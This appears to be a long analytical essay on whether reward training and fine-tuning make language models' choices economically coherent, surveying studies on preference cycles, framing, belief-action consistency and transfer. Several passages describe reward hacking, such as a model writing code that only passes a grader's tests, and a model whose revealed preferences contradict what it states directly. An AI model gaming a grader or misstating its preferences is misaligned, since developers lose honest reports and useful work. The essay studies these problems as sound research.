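Models get far more practice than traders. A collector who makes six trades a month makes 72 a year, whereas a model can make millions of graded attempts during training. Developers can also have a model attempt the same task several times and compare the scores, which nobody can do with a real trade. This comparison only helps if the attempts differ. If a model swaps 6.8% of the time, about a third of all batches of 16 attempts will contain no swaps to compare with the decisions not to swap.

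This much practice could remove errors that are too small for people to notice, such as golfers' slightly lower success rate on birdie putts than on similar putts for par. A training algorithm does not need to detect the pattern, because the small adjustments it makes after each batch of attempts can add up to a correction even when each one is mostly noise. A robot trained to putt and rewarded for taking fewer strokes would be unlikely to learn to treat par as special.

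Markets also change who is trading, which makes it hard to separate selection from treatment. Reinforcement learning mostly changes a single model, so developers can measure the treatment effect directly by testing the model before and after training. Selection occurs when developers discard weaker versions or customers stop using a poor product.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that markets and evolution plan poorly and work slowly, but they respond to real outcomes, so they can limit the damage from faster methods, such as reward training, that may be biased. On this view, a company that trains its models on a badly designed reward should eventually lose to its rivals. But customers will push a company to fix its model's incoherence only if the incoherence harms them and they can trace the harm to the model, much as clients can push fund managers to sell better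 only if they can see the results of past sales.

### Who exploits the mistakes

Traders can profit from another trader's inconsistencies, so they have a reason to look for them. In ordinary reward training, nobody profits from a model's mistakes, and the grader usually scores each answer without checking whether it conflicts with the model's other answers. This difference mattered for people, whose preference reversals faded when experimenters charged them for reversals but hardly changed in Loomes, Starmer and Sugden's auctions.

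Developers can add the exploiter that reward training lacks. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes training language models against an artificial trader that takes advantage of inconsistent prices. One test measured whether the price a model puts on a claim is consistent with the price it puts on the claim being false. Median exploitability was 0.282 in the control condition and 0.118 with only the anchor, another part of the method. Adding the trader reduced it to 0.0015.

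A model can also avoid exploitation by being overconfident. If it gives a claim a probability of 100% and its denial 0%, no combination of bets on the two guarantees a profit against the model, even if the claim is false. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* attributes at least part of the apparent gain in coherence among larger models to this overconfidence.

A system that one trader cannot exploit may still lose resources to a cleverer trader, or to one who deals in different goods. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that a system acts like an agent if you cannot pump resources out of it, and the other wants to add "with respect to you".

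In reward training, the model may also exploit the grader by earning reward in ways the developers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that developers cannot patch every gap in a reward, because longer tasks allow far more possible actions and stronger optimisation searches them more thoroughly. A model that exploits these gaps may still be coherent. If a program grades software by running ten tests, a model that writes code to pass those tests and do nothing else is pursuing a consistent goal effectively. More training could therefore make a model both more coherent and less useful.

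### Two prices for an hour

Money pumps penalise a conflict between two answers, whereas a reward usually depends on how well the model does one task. Suppose developers train one model to arrange deliveries and, separately, to book travel. The delivery grader values each hour saved at $10 and subtracts what the model spends. The travel grader does the same but values an hour at $40. The model learns both tasks perfectly, so it refuses to pay $15 to save an hour on a delivery but pays $30 to save an hour on a trip.

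If the owner cares equally about both kinds of hour, these choices conflict. Neither reward penalises the conflict, because each grader scores only its own task, and the model gets full marks on both. The model has domain-local coherence, meaning its choices are consistent within each practised task but not between tasks.

Now suppose the model has a single budget of $90 for both tasks and earns reward for the total number of hours saved. It can save six hours on deliveries at $15 each or three hours on trips at $30 each. If it keeps its old prices, it saves three hours instead of six, so the inconsistency now lowers its reward. No single value for an hour could explain this choice, because anyone willing to pay $30 for an hour should have bought the $15 hours first.

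*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes the same argument about a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He could spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $10,000 on hygiene training for nurses that saves an expected 100 lives. If no single price per life fits his decisions, he could save more lives with the same money, leaving aside complications with options too large for the budget. This depends on him having one budget and one aim. Two administrators with separate budgets could each use a consistent price per life and still save fewer lives in total than if they pooled their money.

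Someone could exploit the model's two prices even before a shared budget exposed them. A broker could pay it $11 to accept an hour's delay on a delivery and charge it $39 to save an hour on a trip. The model would accept both deals, and its owner would lose $28 without saving any time overall. Training would correct this only if it included such a broker or budget. Even then, the correction would be slow if the model rarely tried buying the cheaper delivery hours first.

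The model might have no reason of its own to change. Grace describes a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. The creature is not incoherent if it cares which day it is, but its makers may want to change it if they don't care about the day. Similarly, a model might consistently value travel time more than delivery time. The difference would then be a mistake only by its owner's standards, and the owner would have to notice it.

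### Learning the grader's values

In repeated auctions, people's stated values moved towards whatever price the experimenters' rule produced, an effect called shaping. Similarly, the model values an hour at $10 or $40 because its graders do, and different graders would have taught it different prices. Consistent behaviour after training may show only that the graders were consistent with each other.

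Plott's discovered preference hypothesis is hard to apply to AI because reward training is meant to teach a model the grader's values. This is closer to shaping, which in people is an alternative to discovering their own preferences. A language model may have picked up tendencies from human writing before reward training, but developers use rewards to change these tendencies, whether or not they form a stable set of preferences.

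A model trained on human ratings can learn the raters' inconsistencies. Suppose people rating medical answers prefer confident ones, while those rating legal answers prefer cautious ones. The model may then learn to sound sure about medicine and unsure about law, even when the evidence is equally good in both, because those answers earn reward. Further training with the same raters would reinforce the difference.

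### Whether broad training could teach general rules

Defenders of the argument can reply that modern language models do not learn each task separately. A model uses the same parameters for every task, so an adjustment that improves how it handles deliveries can also change how it books travel. Two prices are easy to memorise, but if a model trains on thousands of tasks, a general procedure, such as working out what else the money could buy, may be easier to learn than thousands of separate rules. The model could then apply that procedure to tasks it has never practised.

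*Learning to Sell* (2026) gives this reply some support. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model with 30 billion parameters to sell several products to several buyers. It earned more for the seller than general-purpose models with over a trillion parameters, which tended to accept poor deals too soon. Its skill carried over when the researchers changed buyers' behavior, the size of the market, the balance of supply and demand, the relationship between buyers' valuations, and the price range.

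The reward in this experiment depended on all the sales together. Selling an item cheaply to the first interested buyer used up both the item and the buyer, so the model had to weigh each deal against the others it might make, as it would under a shared budget. But all the new tests also involved selling, so they do not show whether the model would choose consistently about anything else.

Broad training favours a single rule only if the graders agree. Suppose the delivery grader rewards choices that value an hour at $10 and the travel grader rewards choices that value it at $40, but sharing parameters leads the model to value an hour at $25 in both tasks. It will lose reward for paying $20 to save an hour on a delivery and for refusing to pay $30 to save an hour on a trip. As long as the model can tell the tasks apart, training will push it back towards separate values for the two tasks,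 and adding more tasks with their own graders may teach it more values.

A model that could examine its own choices might detect the conflict without a grader's help, as Omohundro expects of self-improving AI. It would still need a reason to increase the total time saved across both tasks, which training on separate rewards might never have provided. Developers could supply that reason by grading many combinations of tasks against one budget and one standard. If the model learned to compare uses of its money in general, it might then handle combinations left out of training.

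## How consistent language models' choices are

Researchers have several ways to measure the coherence of a language model, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | Sign of incoherence |
|---|---|
| Cycles | The model prefers a mug to a pen, a pen to chocolate, and chocolate to a mug |
| Fit of a utility function | No single set of scores for the outcomes predicts the model's choices between them |
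| Belief and action | The model gives an event a 90% chance but bets as if it were unlikely |
| Stability across wordings | The choice changes when only the wording, the language or the order of the options does |

### One ranking for 500 outcomes

The best-known evidence of coherence uses the first two measures. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair several times, in both orders, so the result was a percentage. For example, a model might choose the parrot in 70% of its answers.

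They then checked random sets of three outcomes for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cycles. The largest models produced one less than 1% of the time.

To test whether one ranking could explain all of a model's choices, the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some randomness. The predicted chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

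Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*))

where Φ turns the difference into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. The outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time, so no set of scores can fit preferences that run in circles. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the scores to some of each model's choices and used them to predict the others. The predictions became more accurate as models became more capable.

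The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Later studies found similar results in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome, and their fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models from ten providers perform the tasks they chose, so the choices were not just hypothetical. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

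### What forced choices leave out

Averaging a model's choices over both orders of the options can hide incoherence. If a model always answers "A", it chooses each option half the time, so the analysis treats it as indifferent, even though the order, which should be irrelevant, determined every answer. Averaging is a sensible way to estimate what a model prefers, but it makes the model look more stable than its users will find it.

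Forcing a choice also removes the option of reporting no preference. The woman in Thornley's example, choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, would have to answer "A" or "B", and her preferential gap would be hard to distinguish from indifference.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes the assumption that each model has one ranking, and proposes that a single model switches between several. Suppose a model picks one of these three rankings at random each time it answers:

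- mug, pen, chocolate
- pen, chocolate, mug
- chocolate, mug, pen

Each ranking is consistent, but overall the model prefers the mug to the pen, the pen to chocolate and chocolate to the mug, each in two thirds of its answers. Large models rarely show such cycles, so their rankings of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes are unlikely to conflict this much. A model could still have several rankings that mostly agree.

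Two results in *Utility Engineering* itself also point to limits on coherence. The paper reports an estimate, calculated from the pattern of choices, that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It adds that GPT-4o may deny any such preference if asked directly. The model's direct answers would then contradict the ranking that fits its choices in the "A or B" task.

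The other result concerns choices between money now and money later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly over the first few months of delay and slowly after that. This curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. People who discount the future this way tend to abandon their own plans. Suppose an agent values a sum that is *n* months away at its amount divided by (1 + 0.1*n*). It values $1,500 in six months at $938, so it takes $1,000 now instead. If both payments are delayed by two years, it values the $1,500 at $375 and the $1,000 at $294, so it plans to wait for the larger sum, but it will change its mind once the $1,000 is available. The researchers always offered the smaller sum immediately, so they did not test whether models reverse their choices. But the models that looked most coherent in pairwise choices were also the ones best described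 by a curve that implies a choice anomaly.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models' preferences motivate them. They had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and told it that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models, which were not told what was at stake, judged the work done for the high-ranked outcome better 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

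The models were capable of doing better, since the judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. The models also responded to what the sponsor would fund, as work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no cause. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking of outcomes need not affect how hard a model works, but weaker evidence that the ranking has no influence on behaviour at all. A human translator might also do equally good work for two charities while clearly preferring one.

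### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reach a less orderly picture by looking at how models fail. An AI could fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing, or by doing something different and senseless each time. They separate the two with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that says 8 half the time and 12 half the time has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have a total error (squared bias plus variance) of 4, but only the first makes the same error every time. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, which is 0% for the first model and 100% for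 the second. This measure is narrower than coherence among choices because it compares a model's repeated attempts at the same task.

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being switched off. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

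Error-incoherence was higher on questions that led models to reason for longer. These questions were generally harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning had considerably higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate as the others.

Longer reasoning looks more like a result of a model's confusion than a cause of it. A model may reason for longer on a particular attempt because it is already confused. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. They did not test what produces the pattern.

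Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions. On easy questions, their errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the errors stayed as inconsistent or became more so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The bigger models learned to head for that point faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

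Averaging several attempts helps because the average of *E* independent answers has 1/*E* the variance of a single answer. The researchers confirmed this with o4-mini. But averaging requires a model to start the task again, which is impossible once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

### How both findings can be right

Mazeika and colleagues found that models become more coherent as they become more capable, while Hägele and colleagues found that they sometimes become less coherent. These results are compatible partly because error-incoherence is variance's share of the total error, so it can rise even as a model's answers vary less. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 3, and a large one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2, the large model has a quarter of the error, but its error-incoherence is 67%, compared with 25% for the small one.

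The two studies also treat randomness differently. If a model chooses the mug over the pen in eight answers out of ten, the accuracy score in *Utility Engineering* treats the mug as its preference, so a utility function that ranks the mug higher is scored as fully correct. *The Hot Mess of AI* counts the other two answers as variance. Larger models were more decisive in *Utility Engineering*, so this difference matters less for them, but a good fit still does not guarantee that a model will give the same answer every time.

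Models are also more likely to make a mistake in longer tasks. Choosing between two outcomes takes a single letter, while repairing software can take dozens of steps. A model that makes the right choice 98% of the time at each step, and never corrects a mistake, has only a 67% chance of completing 20 steps without one. Its preferences could therefore be almost perfectly ordered, and it could still behave erratically over a long task.

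Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This conclusion depends on the kind of task they studied. Most of their tasks had clear right answers, and they did not think developers had rewarded the wrong thing. They acknowledge that where the training goal is badly specified, bias could account for most of the error as models improve. A model that reliably exploits a faulty grader would have very low error-incoherence.

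### Stated beliefs and decisions

A model's decisions should also agree with the probabilities it gives. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They estimated the model's apparent degree of belief in each case as a single number, and used it to predict answers they had left out of the estimate.

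The predictions worked well for the most capable models, but weaker models were much less predictable. For the most capable models, the predictions usually put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability from the best models had more than 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

Predictability alone is a lenient test, because the method fits a separate threshold to each prompt. A model could be perfectly predictable even if it always reported a probability of 60% but bet as if the probability were 30%. Smolin and Wilder therefore also compared the thresholds across three versions of the same decision. The prompt might tell the model to test a patient if the chance of disease is above one third, state that missing a case is twice as bad as an unnecessary test, or describe testing as a bet that wins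 two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. All three imply the same threshold for an agent that maximises its average score. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet. In the strongest model shown, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, such differences had largely disappeared.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a different test on medical diagnosis. Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% chance of being ill, but decides to treat 20 of them. If those 20 are ill more often than the rest, the decisions contain information that the stated probability left out. Models showed such discrepancies, but they were small in the strongest models.

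Older models did much worse on a prediction market. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were, then showed them the market's odds and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. Each model took the side its own probability implied in at most 79% of its bets, and in many cases the GPT models' bets were inconsistent with their probabilities more often than not. Most of the seven had made the same kind of bet correctly on a fair coin. Models with well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, were hardly more consistent than the others.

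Part of this gap may arise because the models stated their beliefs before seeing the market price, and a sensible forecaster might revise her opinion after seeing it. If she came to agree with the market completely, either side of the bet would be equally good, and half her bets would look inconsistent with her earlier statements. This explanation fits the study's other results less easily. Models often failed to use a reliable search tool when they had little confidence in an answer, and when a user objected, they gave up answers they had been confident about.

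Models also tend to answer when they should decline. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was informative, but they mostly failed to act on it when wrong answers were heavily penalized. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses ten, a model should answer only when it is more than about 91% confident. Current training may give models little practice in declining, since most tests reward a lucky guess.

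The belief a model acts on can vary between attempts. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model can therefore act in line with its belief on every attempt and still reach different decisions. Smolin and Wilder would see this as coherence, and Hägele and colleagues would see it as variance.

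### Framing, ownership and price

Of the anomalies seen in human experiments, framing has been studied most in current models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose almost as if to maximise their average payoff. They were barely affected by the order of the gambles or by whether the payoffs were gains or losses. Conversational models were strongly affected by both, and were more sensitive to gains and losses than people were.

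Comparing versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning explained the difference between the conversational and reasoning groups. For example, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B was in the conversational group, while its mathematical version was in the reasoning group. This is an encouraging sign that training on one thing can improve consistency in another, but calculating averages is close to what mathematical training teaches, and the study used only three basic pairs of gambles.

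The scoring also favours agents that calculate averages, because it counts a model as consistent if the model reverses its choice when gains become losses of the same size. An agent that only compares average payoffs prefers a 50% chance of $100 to a sure $45, and a sure loss of $45 to a 50% chance of losing $100. A cautious agent would take the sure option both times and score as inconsistent, although one stable set of preferences could explain both choices.

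Framing can more easily affect advice given in words. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on high-stakes decisions, stating the same probability as either a chance of gain or a chance of loss. According to the summary in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), the type of recommendation changed in about a third of the matched sets. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were reversals. The researchers used the setting that minimises randomness, so chance is unlikely to explain so many changes.

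A model that resists framing may still be prone to other biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of eight biases in which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models but did no better on the remaining seven.

People usually ask more to sell a good than they would pay to buy it, which is called the endowment effect. The models in *Sparks of Rationality* did the reverse, so the effect does not seem to have carried over from people in its usual form. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested a related idea in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that bidding one's true value is best. Models underbid by 2.67 on average, and by 3.40 when the instructions gave them some money first and described payment as a deduction from it. This shows that describing money as already theirs affected their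 bids, but it does not show that they value goods more once they own them.

Models' prices can also vary greatly with the language of the prompt. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models decided how much money would make up for an inconvenience such as a delay. Translating the prompt from English into another language nearly always raised the amount they required, in some cases about a hundredfold. Differences in the cost of living did not clearly explain the pattern.

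Direct tests of preference reversal in current models are scarce. The closest is *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), in which models read a description of what a person likes, then valued single items and compared pairs of offers on that person's behalf. No single scale of dollar values could account for both kinds of judgment, a conflict similar to preference reversal in people. But the models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so their inconsistency may reflect poor guesses about that person as much as any conflict in their own choices.

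### Copied biases and trained ones

A model could pick up an anomaly in pretraining, when it learns to predict human writing, or in post-training, when developers teach it to be a useful assistant. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses two invented currencies to test directly whether models copy human biases. It tells models that Tenits and Tanas are worth the same, but that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. It then offers choices in which favouring Tenits costs money. This bias could not have been in the training data, so a model that favours Tenits is copying what it has just read about people, and the paper's title describes the result as mimicry.

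Comparing a model before and after post-training is a more general method, and early results suggested that post-training causes the biases. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found that models from that period showed little or no bias after pretraining but clear human-like biases after developers trained them to follow instructions. Such comparisons can mislead, since a model that has not learned to answer questions may show no bias only because its answers are almost random.

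*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) avoided this problem by swapping instruction data between models with different pretraining. If instruction data were the source of the models' biases, the biases should have swapped too, but they mostly did not. Models with the same pretraining still had similar biases, whichever instruction data they were trained on. The two studies can both be right if pretraining creates a bias and instruction training makes it show in the model's answers.

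Later training stages can still add bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias in Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers release a copy after each stage. The proportion of bias was 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after training on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better, and 51.5% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Part of the bias was present after pretraining and hardly changed, while the rest kept growing. Reinforcement learning did not correct it, which is unsurprising if the reward depended only on correct answers. However, this is one small model, and Ge and colleagues' results suggest that similar training can reduce other biases.

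The behavior developers reward seems to matter more than the training method. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a preference for harmless options through the training of two larger Olmo models. This preference is not an anomaly, but its development can be traced in the same way. It appeared suddenly in the chat model when developers trained it on pairs of answers. The reasoning model went through the same stage but did not acquire the preference. The chat model's pairs differed in how the answers treated a user, while the reasoning model's pairs differed in the quality of their reasoning.

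## Whether coherence trained into language models reaches new domains

If models learn whatever their training demonstrates or rewards, developers could deliberately train them to be coherent. It is less clear whether that coherence would extend to decisions the training didn't cover. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested this by teaching models to decide or reason consistently and then giving them unfamiliar problems. Others used rewards to train models on mathematics or code and then tested them in other domains. Offering mugs to sportscard dealers was a roughly similar test of whether people's trading experience carries over to other goods.

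### Teaching a model to act on its beliefs

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly. The researchers took 20 public datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance, education and equipment failure, and described ten cases from each in ordinary prose. One case describes a 27-year-old student who passed none of four courses in the first semester and none of five in the second. A model first read this evidence alone and estimated the probability that the student would drop out. The researchers averaged five such estimates. In a new conversation, the model read the same evidence together with the costs of each possible mistake, gave a probability again, and chose whether to offer the student academic support.

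Let *p* be the probability of dropping out, *c*FP the cost of a false positive (supporting a student who would have stayed anyway) and *c*FN the cost of a false negative (failing to support one who leaves). The expected costs are

supporting the student: (1 − *p*) × *c*FP

doing nothing: *p* × *c*FN

These are equal at the threshold

*p*\* = *c*FP / (*c*FP + *c*FN)

and a coherent model offers support whenever its probability is at least that high. In the student's case, unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or 0.091. Support is worthwhile even for a student with a 15% chance of leaving, because offering it unnecessarily would cost 85 on average and doing nothing would cost 150. If the two costs were the other way round, the threshold would be 0.909.

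A model can fail this test in two ways. It may change its probability after reading the costs, although the costs are not evidence about the student, or it may choose an action that conflicts with the probability it has just given. The final decision alone would not reveal which failure occurred.

When six small models from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families answered directly, without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they had stated. Deciding by coin toss would produce a contradiction half the time. The larger of the six models did hardly any better. Leading models are much more consistent, but many organisations need small ones to keep running costs low or to keep data on their own computers.

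Yamin and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired answer. Each answer gave the model's own original probability, followed by whichever action had the lower expected cost at that probability. The researchers were training for coherence, not accuracy, so they never corrected the probability. A model that had wrongly given the student a 30% chance of leaving was still trained to answer 30%.

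The researchers kept five of the 20 datasets out of training to test whether what the models learned would carry over to new subjects. They also described every decision in eight ways, for example as an insurance purchase, a bet or a trade, and left out two of these descriptions at a time.

The decision rule carried over almost intact to new subjects. For five of the six models, the error rate on new subjects was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower. The rule carried over less well to new kinds of payoff. When training had left out a whole class of descriptions, such as both bets and trades, models that answered directly still made contradictory choices in 16% to 43% of decisions. These rates were better than before training, but the highest was not far from chance.

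A made-up example shows why the description matters. Suppose both mistakes cost 100, so the threshold is 0.5. Described as an insurance problem, the choice is whether to pay a premium of 100 to avoid a loss of 200. Buying the policy needlessly wastes 100, and going without it when the loss occurs leaves the owner 100 worse off than if they had bought it. A model that had only learned to divide one number by the sum of both would calculate 100/300, or 0.33, and wrongly buy insurance against a 40% risk. To get the right answer, it has to work out what each mistake costs, and practice with other descriptions may not teach it to do that.

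The stability of the models' probabilities showed the reverse pattern. New descriptions hardly affected it, but on new subjects the costs shifted the probabilities two to three times as much as on familiar ones, though still less than before training. The two skills may have transferred differently because the formula is the same for students and machines, while an estimate of the risk depends on what the model has learned about the subject.

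Models trained to reason before answering made the fewest mistakes. Three of the larger ones misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar descriptions. But those three had little room to improve, because they had made mistakes in only 5% to 8% of cases before training when simply asked to reason. On entirely new classes of payoff, three of the six models did worse after this training than they had when simply asked to reason. Training on some forms of a problem had apparently made these three less coherent on others.

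In a second experiment, the researchers hid one or both costs in half of the cases and replaced them with an irrelevant detail, such as how long the support takes to arrange. A coherent model should then identify what is missing and make no decision. Untrained models that answered directly correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six models did so in at least 93% of cases.

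However, learning to spot missing costs interfered with using costs correctly. Among models that reasoned first, those trained on both tasks misapplied the costs in 9% to 50% of the complete cases, compared with 2% to 18% for models trained only on complete cases. Five of the six models did best when one specialist checked whether the information was complete and another made the decision. If training had taught a general disposition to be coherent, we would expect learning one task to help with the other.

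These results show that developers can teach coherence, but they don't show that rewards produce it. The models saw the coherent answer in every example, whereas a trader or a model that learns from rewards has to try that answer before it can be reinforced. The experiment also tests only one part of coherence, whether a model's choice between two actions follows from its belief. A model could pass this test and still ask more to sell a mug than it would pay to buy one.

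### Learning from a teacher who guesses

A coherent agent should also revise its beliefs in line with new evidence. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated customer, who then revealed which flight they preferred. The model had to infer the customer's fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price from these choices.

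The researchers also wrote a program, the Bayesian assistant, that applied Bayes' rule exactly. It recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 stayed at 37%, barely better than guessing. Human volunteers improved from 39% to 47%.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned some models on recommendations from an assistant that always chose the customer's preferred flight, and others on recommendations from the Bayesian assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds because it had little evidence. The table shows how often Gemma 2 was right after five rounds, including on two tasks it had not practised.

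| Task | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights (practised) | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The Bayesian assistant made mistakes but was the better teacher, including for the other two models the researchers trained. A likely reason is that nobody can know in the first round which flight a stranger will choose. A correct answer in that round contains information the model could not have had, so copying it teaches the model little about how to use evidence. The Bayesian assistant's guess shows what the evidence supports. A reward for correct recommendations would also depend on luck, although the comparison did not include one.

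The hotel task had almost the same structure as the flight task. The shopping task was a harder test because it used descriptions of real products and goals that a simple list of preferences cannot capture. Training on flights also helped with shopping, but less than training on shopping itself. All three tasks involve inferring what a customer wants from earlier choices, so they do not show whether the models would also update better on other kinds of evidence, such as medical evidence.

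In a follow-up study, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) estimated Gemma's beliefs about a customer from its internal activity. They then altered those beliefs and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The model trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses responded correctly 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model trained on correct answers did so 52% of the time, so its recommendations seem to have depended little on its beliefs.

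The researchers also fed each model's estimated beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This brought the Bayesian-trained model's recommendations only 2 percentage points closer to the Bayesian assistant's, compared with 9 points for the other model's. The Bayesian-trained model was therefore already using its beliefs about as well as it could, and most of its remaining mistakes came from errors in those beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model is still not a genuine Bayesian decision-maker. They examined only the flight task, so they did not test whether the same internal process produced the gains on hotels and shopping.

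### Adding rewards to economics lessons

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,800 economics questions, mostly about strategy in games, auctions and long-term relationships. The set included 75 questions on the endowment effect, 75 on the tendency to overvalue guaranteed outcomes and 25 on inconsistent choices over time.

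In training, the model first learned from 868 worked solutions written by a stronger model. It then answered questions and earned 5 points for a correct answer, lost 3 for a wrong one and lost slightly more for an answer in the wrong format. On 300 new questions, it got 145 right before training, 179 after the worked solutions and 186 after the reward stage. The last improvement is small enough to be due to chance. These totals combine all 15 question types, so they do not show whether the model became less prone to the endowment effect.

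To test for transfer, the model played ten games against itself, 20 times each, although it had never practised playing. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only their own move. The model reached one in 59% of plays before training, 62.5% after the worked solutions and 68.5% after the reward stage. One game accounts for all of the first increase. The second was more evenly spread, with the rate rising in seven games and falling in one. Even so, a difference as large as six percentage points would arise by chance about one time in five.

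Reaching an equilibrium is also different from being coherent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for two self-interested players to defect, which leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. A player who cares about the other person's payoff may cooperate every time and still be coherent. The games therefore measure how well the model pursues one goal, the highest payoff for itself, and how well it predicts an opponent with the same goal.

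Zhou and colleagues also tried training the original model with rewards alone, without the worked solutions. Despite careful tuning, this training never fully converged, perhaps because the model gave too few good answers for the rewards to reinforce. The evidence is limited to one small model and a brief mention in an appendix. It is still a reason not to assume that rewards alone will produce economic rationality, since the rewards worked only after the model had learned from worked solutions.

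### From mathematics and code to other work

Most reinforcement learning on reasoning uses mathematics and code, because a program can check the answers. Researchers have done many tests of how far the benefits extend to other domains, but they have usually measured accuracy rather than the consistency of a model's choices. Their results are still relevant, because consistent choice is unlikely to extend further than the reasoning it relies on.

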